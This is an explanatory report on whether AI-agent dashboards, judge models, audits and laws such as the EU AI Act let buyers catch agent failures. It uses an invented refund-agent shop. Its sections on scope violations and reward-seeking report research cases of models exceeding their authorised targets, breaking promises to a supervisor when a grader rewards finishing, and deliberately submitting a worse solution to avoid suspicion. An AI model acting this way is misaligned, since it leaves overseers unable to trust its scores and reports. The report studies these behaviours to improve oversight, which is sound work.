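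How a buyer should respond to an alarm depends on the cause of the failure. A hard task may need a person, a weak model may need replacing, and a run that went wrong by chance may only need a retry. Shi and Assunção found that chance accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes across repeated runs of two older Llama models. Retrying could therefore fix many failures, but the predictors mostly flagged hard tasks, where a second attempt would probably fail too.

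It is hard to justify stopping an agent because of such an alarm. In a simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping suspicious runs early let agents solve more tasks within a fixed budget only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. A weaker signal could still be useful to a buyer who only opens the flagged trace, since that doesn't stop any good runs.

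Most of this evidence comes from coding. The same researchers found a similar pattern of task differences in simulated customer service, but they did not test trace-based alarms as thoroughly there. If the pattern holds, the shop would gain more by learning which kinds of return its agent handles badly than by looking for bad runs among similar returns. Returns from orders with several items might be one such kind. Agentforce already groups sessions by what the customer wanted, which could help if someone has checked enough outcomes in each group.

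### Actions outside the task's scope

An agent that uses a system or account its task doesn't cover has already done something wrong, so counting these uses is worthwhile even if the count doesn't predict later failures. Counting them requires a written list of what the task allows and a complete record of what the agent accessed.

AI companies now measure this behaviour directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This one test doesn't measure how reliably a dashboard would catch a model that oversteps.

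Microsoft's risk flags cover some violations of this kind, but the shop would have to write down its own limits. To catch the split refund, it would need a limit on the total paid to each customer as well as a list of allowed tools and amounts.

### Judge-model scores

A judge model can consider context that counts leave out, such as whether an answer matches the returns policy. *Salesforce Makes Agent Observability GA, Extending the Agentic SDLC* (2025), an article about the product's November 2025 release, describes a rating for each session, from high to very low, with a short explanation. It does not report how often the ratings match those of human experts.

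A buyer can measure that by having an expert rate a sample of sessions without seeing the judge's scores first. The simple percentage of agreement can mislead, though. Suppose the expert finds 50 bad sessions among 1,000. The judge flags 20 of those and 30 good ones. The two agree on 940 sessions, or 94%, but a judge that rated every session as good would agree on 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

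```
(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)
/ (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

Since the expert and the judge each call 5% of sessions bad, they would agree on 90.5% of sessions by chance (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa is therefore about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The buyer should also look at the detection rate, which is 40%.

A reviewer given a score for a whole session still has to find the faulty step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives some idea of how well a model can do this. Claude, following written instructions, marked the step where the error entered in 88 failed runs for which people had already marked the decisive mistake. Claude and the people chose the same step in 45% of runs and were within one step of each other in 59%. They were within one step in 66% of runs in a group with a median length of about nine steps,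 and in 45% of runs in a group with a median of 33.

Claude could disagree with the people without being wrong, because the first deviation and the decisive mistake can be different steps. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step than they did, often because the plan already contained a false assumption. In 11 it chose a later one, which the researchers regard as a real disagreement. Claude was also told in advance that every run had failed, whereas a judge on a dashboard first has to work out whether a run failed.

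### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge is most useful when it makes mistakes on different cases from the agent. Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 refunds wrong and the judge misjudges 10% of all refunds. If their errors are unrelated, the judge will miss about five of the agent's 50 mistakes. If both models tend to get the same confusing orders wrong, the judge could miss 25 of the 50 and its overall accuracy would still be 90%, so that figure wouldn't reveal the difference.

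There is indirect evidence that different models struggle with the same cases. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments. This suggests that using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the agent's. However, neither model was acting as a judge, so the study doesn't measure how often a judge repeats an agent's mistakes.

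Giving a judge different evidence may help more than using a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that an independent judge could have caught 74% of the failures by reading evidence the agents had ignored. That estimate is an AI annotator's opinion, and nobody tested it by rerunning the agents with such a judge. At the shop, a judge would need to see the warehouse record, not just the conversation, to notice that the customer returned the kettle.

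Rabanser and colleagues also used an AI judge to check the customer-service runs for broken rules, including unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and attempts to get around policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, though recent models committed far fewer violations overall. The researchers list their reliance on an AI judge as a limitation. A low number of flags is reassuring only if someone knows how many violations the judge misses, as the monitors' uneven results on Anthropic's incidents also showed.

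### What happens when an agent learns the score

A score that works well can become less useful once a company uses it to improve the agent. The agent can raise its score by doing better work or by producing work that only looks better to the judge, and training rewards both. In this invented example, the judge rates 100 sessions before and after the company trains the agent on the judge's scores.

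| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that were really good | 80 | 82 |
| Good sessions with a high score | 76 | 80 |
| Bad sessions with a high score | 4 | 14 |
| All high scores | 80 | 94 |
| Bad sessions that a low score exposes | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |

The dashboard would show a 14-point improvement when the work had improved by only two points. Worse, most of the remaining failures would now have high scores, so a reviewer who opened only the low-scoring sessions would rarely see them.

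Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training makes models care more about what their grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. The experiment with the clearest result worked like this:

1. The researchers made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences.
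3. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.
4. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

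These versions had no safety training, no customer used them, and the tendency did not grow equally on every task the researchers tried. But the experiment explains why good scores can't settle whether an agent is trustworthy. A model that shares the developer's aim and a model that pursues only the grader's approval behave identically and get the same score as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. They behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

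A less than perfect score doesn't prove honesty either. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Most buyers don't train models, but they do edit an agent's instructions until its quality score rises, and they choose between versions by comparing scores. This optimises the score less strongly than training does, and the edit often fixes a real problem, such as when it merges two incomplete policy articles. But selecting by score can still favour instructions that suit the AI judge without improving the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability figures without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

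### Which figures deserve the most weight?

Ranking these figures involves some judgement, because the studies used different tasks and several of the figures have not been tested on live agents. Actions outside a written limit rank first for misaligned behaviour because they are themselves violations, not because an experiment showed that they predict one. Some figures also need data that neither Agent 365 nor Agentforce has by default, such as checked outcomes or the shop's order records.

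| Strength of the case for it | Ordinary errors | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, within limits | Failure rate for the same kind of task (finds hard tasks, not bad runs); error rate and response time (outages only) | Actions outside a written limit (only if the limit exists and the log is complete) |
| Partial | Stated confidence; disagreement between repeated runs; reversals and repeat contacts | Approvals that should have happened but didn't; security risk flags |
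| Weak or unknown | Judge scores that nobody has compared with an expert's; retries, loops and run length | Judge scores, especially after training on them; errors left by refused attempts |
| None, or misleading | Activity counts; agent run-time; deflection rate | Activity counts; resolution and deflection rates; stated confidence; consistency |

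## Do audits and legal duties turn displays into oversight?

Few buyers will test for themselves whether a dashboard's figures predict failures. Most rely on outside assurance, such as an auditor's report, a certificate or a law that requires human oversight. That assurance is much more useful if someone has checked that the buyer's staff would catch a failure, not just that they have a dashboard.

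Audit theatre is checking that produces evidence that a check took place without testing the thing at stake. The idea goes back to *The Audit Society* (1997), in which Michael Power, a professor of accounting, wrote of "rituals of verification". Power described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other services whose quality outsiders can't easily judge. Auditors tended to examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and organisations learned to produce records that auditors could check.

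Suppose an auditor asks the shop how it supervises its refund agent. The customer-service manager prints the dashboard every Monday, signs it and files it, so the auditor finds 52 signed pages, one for each week. The page for the week of the $600 television refund counts it as a resolved case. The auditor has confirmed that the manager looks at the dashboard, but not that the dashboard would reveal a bad refund.

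### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. These employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. By a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and comply with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

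For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These figures don't show that the other employers, about 95% in the case of audits, broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have put the report where nobody could find it. The study calls this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

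Employers have considerable discretion to decide that they are not covered. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer may also sincerely believe that its recruiters make the decisions when they rely heavily on the score, as the Greek teachers did.

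Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but *Null Compliance* suggests that employers could also be using their discretion to withhold bad results, which could help someone sue. If 70 of 100 employers got good results and all published them, while only 2 of the other 30 published theirs, 97% of the published audits would show good results.

The city's own checks were weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 are real, the department caught at most about 6%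 of the problems.

The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a lack of complaints was weak evidence of compliance. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would at least bring inspectors closer to the tools themselves. The 17 problems concern compliance with the audit law, and nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination.

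A later state review, which City & State (2026) reported in August, looked at AI tools that city agencies use themselves and criticised the city for relying on those agencies to report them. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting or more tools, and in either case the count doesn't show how many tools went unreported.

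### What a certificate covers

Buyers of business software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security. The vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which covers whether the system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation.

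ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. A certificate means that an outside body has audited this management system, but it does not certify any particular agent.

| Document | What it can tell the shop | What it leaves open |
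|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Whether the vendor's controls, such as limits on who can edit logs, were well designed on a given date | Whether the controls worked afterwards |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year | Whether a reviewer would recognise a split refund |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the organisation has a working process for managing AI risks | How many failures that process catches |

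Even under processing integrity, which sounds closest to what the shop needs, the accountant tests the controls that the vendor has described, and the shop's $200 limit is unlikely to be one of them. To test a weekly review, an auditor would typically pick a few weeks and ask for proof that the review took place, and the manager's signed pages would be enough. Neither scheme requires the auditor to show reviewers known failures and count how many they catch.

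A SOC 2 Type 2 report can still be good evidence that a vendor keeps its logs and restricts access to them, which supports the first step in the chain of oversight. It also lists the exceptions the accountant found, so it is worth reading past the first page. Many SOC 2 reports include a list of controls the vendor assumes its customers will carry out. If that list includes reviewing the agent's activity, the vendor is relying on the buyer to supervise the agent, even though the buyer may be showing the report to its own auditor as proof of supervision.

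A law that Illinois passed in 2026 requires annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It does not apply to a business that only deploys an agent.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring oversight itself. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for recruitment or credit scoring, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The refund agent probably isn't covered by these rules, but an agent the shop used to shortlist job applicants in the EU probably would be.

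The Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the buyer the "deployer". Four of its articles bear directly on dashboards and logs.

| Article | Main duty | Step in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Recording |
| 13 | The vendor must make the system clear enough for the buyer to interpret its output, and must describe the oversight measures | Display |
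| 14 | The vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stop it | Noticing, judging and acting |
| 26 | The buyer must assign competent people, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk | Noticing, judging and acting |

Together these duties cover the whole chain, which neither certificate does. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the people in charge of oversight to have competence, training, authority and support. In Agent 365, by contrast, someone can have permission to see a problem but not to fix it. However, none of the four articles sets a detection rate, so a company can't cite a number to show it has done enough.

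Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, help the vendor follow the product after sale, and help the buyer monitor it. The Act doesn't prescribe a format or particular fields for these logs, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended and who verified the results. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires two people to confirm each match separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The hiring agent's log could apparently satisfy Article 12 without recording who reviewed a shortlist or for how long.

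The vendor strongly influences how the buyer monitors the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the vendor to describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* sets the broader aim that the buyer should be able to understand the output and use it appropriately. Article 26 requires the buyer to monitor the system based on the vendor's instructions. If those instructions mention only error rates and response times, a buyer could follow them closely and miss every silent failure. The vendor might then have breached its duty to make effective oversight possible, but the buyer would still not know about the failures.

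Buyers must keep logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for an incident like Anthropic's in January.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for recruitment and similar uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply even if the standards are late again. Until then, nobody can measure whether the duties make buyers catch more failures.

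### A duty to be aware

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Vendors must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They mainly criticize it for requiring awareness of the bias without regulating its causes.

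Those causes include tiredness, workload, poor training, screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, while the buyer controls the workload and most of the training. Yet Article 14 places the explicit duty on the vendor alone. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will treat it as a duty to display a notice.

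Suppose a recruiter at the shop has to approve 300 of the hiring agent's decisions before lunch. A banner warning about automation bias would make the recruiter aware of the problem but wouldn't provide more time. Earlier research also gives little reason to expect warnings to help much, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the law more strictly. They think a vendor must check whether its measures work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They also think buyers share this duty wherever buyers control the causes, because Article 26 requires competent and well-supported staff. Their reading is plausible, but no court has yet had to apply these duties.

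Even on that reading, a violation would be hard to prove. A recruiter who approves one bad recommendation may have been careless, or may have considered the case and agreed. Showing that people are deferring to a machine usually takes many decisions or an experiment. Often there is also no agreed right answer to compare the decisions with. If the hiring agent invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, a vendor's 80% rule would flag the result as unfair because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but a manager who read the applications might reasonably disagree.

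A stronger duty could also lead a vendor that worries about fines to design its system so that reviewers doubt good results as well as bad ones. The extra mistakes would hurt the buyer, and some applicants would lose interviews they should have had.

There is also a loophole like the one in New York. Laux and Ruschemeier describe an exemption that lets a vendor decide for itself that a system in a listed area, such as education or credit scoring, poses no significant risk. One ground for the exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. If reviewers defer to the system, it may meet that condition formally but not in practice.

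They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. The most demanding version would involve testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system.

### Who gains from a good-looking record

A vendor chooses what its dashboard displays and has an interest in figures that look good. The buyer needs something to show its auditors, customers and regulators, and printing the dashboard costs far less than testing the people who review the agent's work. If the shop ran such a test and found that its recruiters caught only half of the hiring agent's errors, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the report against it. *Null Compliance* describes the same incentive for employers, who may prefer not to know whether their tools are biased.

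Buyers have less incentive to ignore an agent's failures when they bear the loss themselves. The shop loses $100 each time its agent refunds the coffee machine instead of the kettle, so it has good reason to find out how often that happens. It sees little loss when the hiring agent rejects a good applicant. Oversight is therefore most likely to be a formality where the failures harm people other than the buyer.

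Naming a person to supervise the agent is an easy way to fill the gap. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter says that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is supervising it. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", according to Passi and Singh.

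Passi and Singh warn that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human reviewer can absorb the blame for a failure that the vendor's design and the employer's staffing made hard to prevent. If the television refund comes to light, the shop has a page the manager signed, and the vendor can point out that the trace had been available.

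Article 26 could give the manager some protection in a high-risk setting because it makes the employer responsible for the reviewer's training, authority and support. Passi and Singh want organisations to assign oversight only to people who also have the time and expertise for it.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how much a buyer depends on what the vendor chooses to reveal. The model had safeguards against several kinds of misuse. When a request triggered a safeguard against hacking or biological weapons, a less powerful model answered and the user saw a notice. For requests about building the most advanced AI models, such as work on the infrastructure for training them, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its help less effective without telling the user.

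Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. It wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic argued that the safeguards would keep Claude from speeding up the work of those most willing to break its terms, which already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

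Researchers and developers, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety, objected within hours, and the company reversed its decision the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told WIRED in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now describes a visible safeguard. In Anthropic's apps, an older Claude model answers instead and the user gets a notice. By default, software that connects directly to the model receives a refusal with a reason.

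A dashboard could easily have missed the original safeguard. The model returned an answer, so there would have been no error to count, and a user who got weak advice might have blamed the difficulty of the task. With the new version, the buyer's software can record and count refusals. Few buyers would have run into the limit, and a shop that processes refunds certainly wouldn't have. But a vendor could limit something else in the same way, and the buyer's logs might contain no sign of it.

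The case also gives some support to disclosure rules. Outsiders could object to the safeguard without catching it in operation, because Anthropic had published it and they read the document closely. The revised card records that the description has changed but no longer contains the original passage, so independent copies such as Willison's are useful for the same reason as an auditor's copy of a log's fingerprint.

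### What logs can do when nobody is watching

People can defend mandatory logs even if nobody watches them, just as an aircraft's flight recorder is worth carrying although nobody watches it during the flight. Logs can help people investigate a failure and decide who should pay for it, and they can discourage companies from being careless.

The evidence is strongest for investigation. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both used stored transcripts to work out what their agents had done, but both had detailed logs and experts to read them. A buyer may have neither, which is why Passi and Singh recommend that organisations deploying agents secure audit rights, including access to incident records and an independent review.

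For liability, the case rests more on legal reasoning than on results. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical way to prove automation bias, and experts would need records of how people made their decisions. Suppose the log shows that a recruiter approved 240 of the hiring agent's recommendations in 20 minutes, or one every five seconds. An expert could tell a court that nobody can assess an application that quickly. If the employer had set that pace, the same log would help the recruiter show that the employer was at fault. Both uses need a log of when a person opened and approved each case, which Article 12 doesn't clearly require for hiring tools. The parties would also have to trust that nobody had altered the log, and Help Net Security warns that ordinary application logs may not prove that to a regulator six months later.

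Deterrence depends on whether companies expect anyone to check. A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule if

```
q × F > c
```

where q is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and c is the cost of complying. Under New York's hiring law, the penalty for one violation that lasts all year could in theory reach $547,500. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer would need to see only a 3.7% chance of paying that penalty for the audit to be worthwhile. But *Null Compliance* knew of no complaints to the city by the time of publication, so many employers probably put the chance lower. Publishing a bad result could also lead to a discrimination claim, which raises c.

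An experiment outside AI shows that better checks can change behaviour. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked with repeat measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

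Both groups of factories had audits, so the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors and from checking their readings. The result may not fully apply to AI agents, because an inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke but may have no independent way to tell whether a hiring decision was right. The shop's refunds are easier to check, since an auditor could compare a random sample with the warehouse's records.

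Logs help least when the harm is hard to reverse. The shop can ask for its money back if it discovers a bad refund after five months, but by the time it discovers that the hiring agent wrongly rejected someone, that job has probably gone to another applicant.

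## What makes a dashboard catch more failures?

The pollution audits in Gujarat improved partly because someone measured the chimneys a second time. A buyer can measure oversight similarly, by hiding known failures among an agent's ordinary runs and counting how many the reviewers find. This count is also the best way to compare remedies, because reviewers' confidence and preferences are poor guides to how many failures they catch.

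### Planted failures

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners like this. Threat image projection is software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the procedure:

1. The software selects between 1% and 4% of bags and projects a threat onto each one at a random position.
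2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it had projected one.
3. If it had, the screener inspects the same bag again without the projection. If it hadn't, staff search the bag.
4. The system records whether the screener caught or missed each projected threat.

Planting threats gives airports a score for each screener, and it may also help screeners find real threats by making threats less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this in a laboratory experiment where 81 people searched for two letters, each present in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary displays, people found 74.4% of the real targets, up from 68.7%. False alarms stayed below 2%.

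The gain depended on which targets the researchers planted. For the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In a separate experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had been finding most often, which may explain the difference.

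A shop that plants only wrong-item refunds will therefore probably make its reviewers better at spotting wrong items but not split payments. It should plant both, and it can't expect much help with kinds of failure nobody has thought of. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because real threats are much rarer than one in ten. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

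Most other methods of helping people notice rare targets have done worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one increased detection: bursts of searches in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback. It also increased false alarms.

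The main drawback of planting targets is more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared two ways of using the same amount of readers' time. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to check planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With images that imitated tumours, the single readers probably found more targets, but their false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. They had become more willing to answer "yes" but no better at telling targets from harmless shapes.

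The readers were mostly students, and airports plant far fewer threats than that. But suppose the shop's reviewer reads 1,000 good runs and flags 200 instead of 70. If each second look costs $3, the extra 130 flags cost $390, so the reviewer would have to catch at least four more failures worth $100 each to cover that cost.

### Making planted failures realistic

A planted failure is a poor test if reviewers can recognise it as a plant. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one projected threat in six looked artificial. For example, a bomb might lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else lay flat. Their model, based on tests with 83 professional screeners, implies that poor alignment makes a threat 6.5 percentage points easier to detect. Most images looked fine, so fixing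 the problem would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

The equivalent in an agent's log would be an order number that doesn't exist, a customer called "Test", or the only trace without a quality score. The shop could avoid most of these by copying real returns and changing only what the failure requires.

Airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the two methods using 1.2 million projected threats and 1,184 covert tests at one European airport. Screeners who did better on projected threats also did better in covert tests, so the researchers consider projected threats a valid measure. But screeners caught a smaller share of the covert items (79%) than of the projected ones. A score on planted failures probably also somewhat overstates the share of real failures that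 would be caught.

A few planted failures also give little information about one person's performance. Screeners each had to see roughly 100 projected threats before their scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.9, which is better for decisions about someone's job, required between 357 and 728 threats per screener, but the average screener saw only 345 in six months. A shop that plants a few dozen failures should use the results to judge its dashboard and procedures, not to rank its staff.

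### Warnings

A warning that the AI can be wrong is very easy to display. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments in which people decided whether pictures of cells showed an invented disease. An AI gave advice on 60 pictures and was always wrong about the 10 pictures of one type.

In the first experiment, people followed the AI's wrong advice on 29% of those pictures when they had read nothing about its accuracy, and on 13% when they had read that 20% of its advice was wrong. When they had read instead that 80% of its advice was correct, the rate was 20%, but the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the error rate from about 30% to 17%.

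The third experiment repeated that warning and added a group that worked without the AI.

| Group | Errors on pictures where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar pictures after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. It may have helped a little afterwards, since the warned group no longer did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

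The published averages also imply that people with the AI got about 6% of all 60 pictures wrong, compared with about 3% for people without it. Buyers therefore can't rely on a warning to undo the harm of bad advice. This doesn't mean that the shop would do better without its agent, because the picture task was easy enough for people to do alone.

In the third experiment, unwarned participants who noticed errors estimated that 19.3% of the AI's advice was wrong, close to the true figure of 16.7%. They still followed it on many of the pictures where it was wrong, so ignorance of the error rate wasn't the main problem. A dashboard banner gives reviewers the same general knowledge of how often an AI fails. The failed checks that helped programmers in the coding experiment were more useful because they pointed to a particular problem.

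### Accountability

People may check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their performance in a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission.

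*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, a study of 52 students, supports the same conclusion. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time misidentified more targets in a simulated combat task than students whose aid was right 80% of the time. The difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing it on airline pilots in a simulator did not significantly affect their performance. Professional pilots may already feel responsible enough that another instruction adds little. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

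What reviewers are held accountable for also affects how many failures they catch. To hold them accountable for accuracy as well as speed, a manager has to know which runs were bad, and can find out by planting failures or checking outcomes. But reviewers who are blamed for misses without having enough time or authority may flag every doubtful run to protect themselves.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

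The Greek teachers saw a proposed score before they graded, and their grades stayed close to it. A dashboard could instead hide the quality score, the green checks and the agent's report until the reviewer has entered a verdict.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals using advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people decide first, then let them change their answer after seeing the advice. Another made them wait for the advice, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, these three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately, but people still followed it sometimes.

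People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. A vendor that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could therefore drop the version that helps reviewers catch more errors. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a buyer's reviewers may not all gain equally.

At the shop, the reviewer would see the customer's request, the order and the returns policy, and write down the correct refund before seeing what the agent paid. For the kettle, the reviewer would write $30, so the $130 payment would stand out. For the television, the reviewer would have to write "needs approval" as well as "$600". The reviewer would be redoing much of the agent's work, which is practical for a sample of runs but not for all 10,000.

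### Checking outcomes outside the agent's records

An outcome check compares the agent's report with a source the agent can't write to. For a sampled refund, a staff member would check the records of the warehouse, payment service, approval queue and bank. These records are better evidence than the agent's answer to a direct question.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives some support for such checks. An AI annotator judged that checking the agent's beliefs against its surroundings was one of the few controls that would have reached most of the paper's 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In the others, the agent would often have repeated the same faulty plan, so people using an undo button still need to find out what went wrong.

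The same study searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, the five-agent team mentioned earlier. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Someone who looked for the cause in the agents' reasoning would be looking in the wrong place, but they could still notice that the answer was wrong by checking it, even without knowing where it came from.

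Software can compare payments with warehouse records for every refund, so the shop needs to sample only for checks that take a person's time, such as calling customers to ask whether their money arrived. Some customers won't answer, and those who received too much may be less willing to talk. Work that an agent did badly can also pass an outcome check, as in the fruit fly example, where the average happened to be close to the right one.

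### Random samples and risk-based samples

The shop can use a random sample of runs to estimate how often its agent fails. A risk-based sample, which concentrates on runs that seem likely to be bad, finds more failures for the same effort but gives a poor estimate of the overall failure rate.

Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly runs involve several items or payments, and staff check a random 200 of those and a random 300 of the other 9,000.

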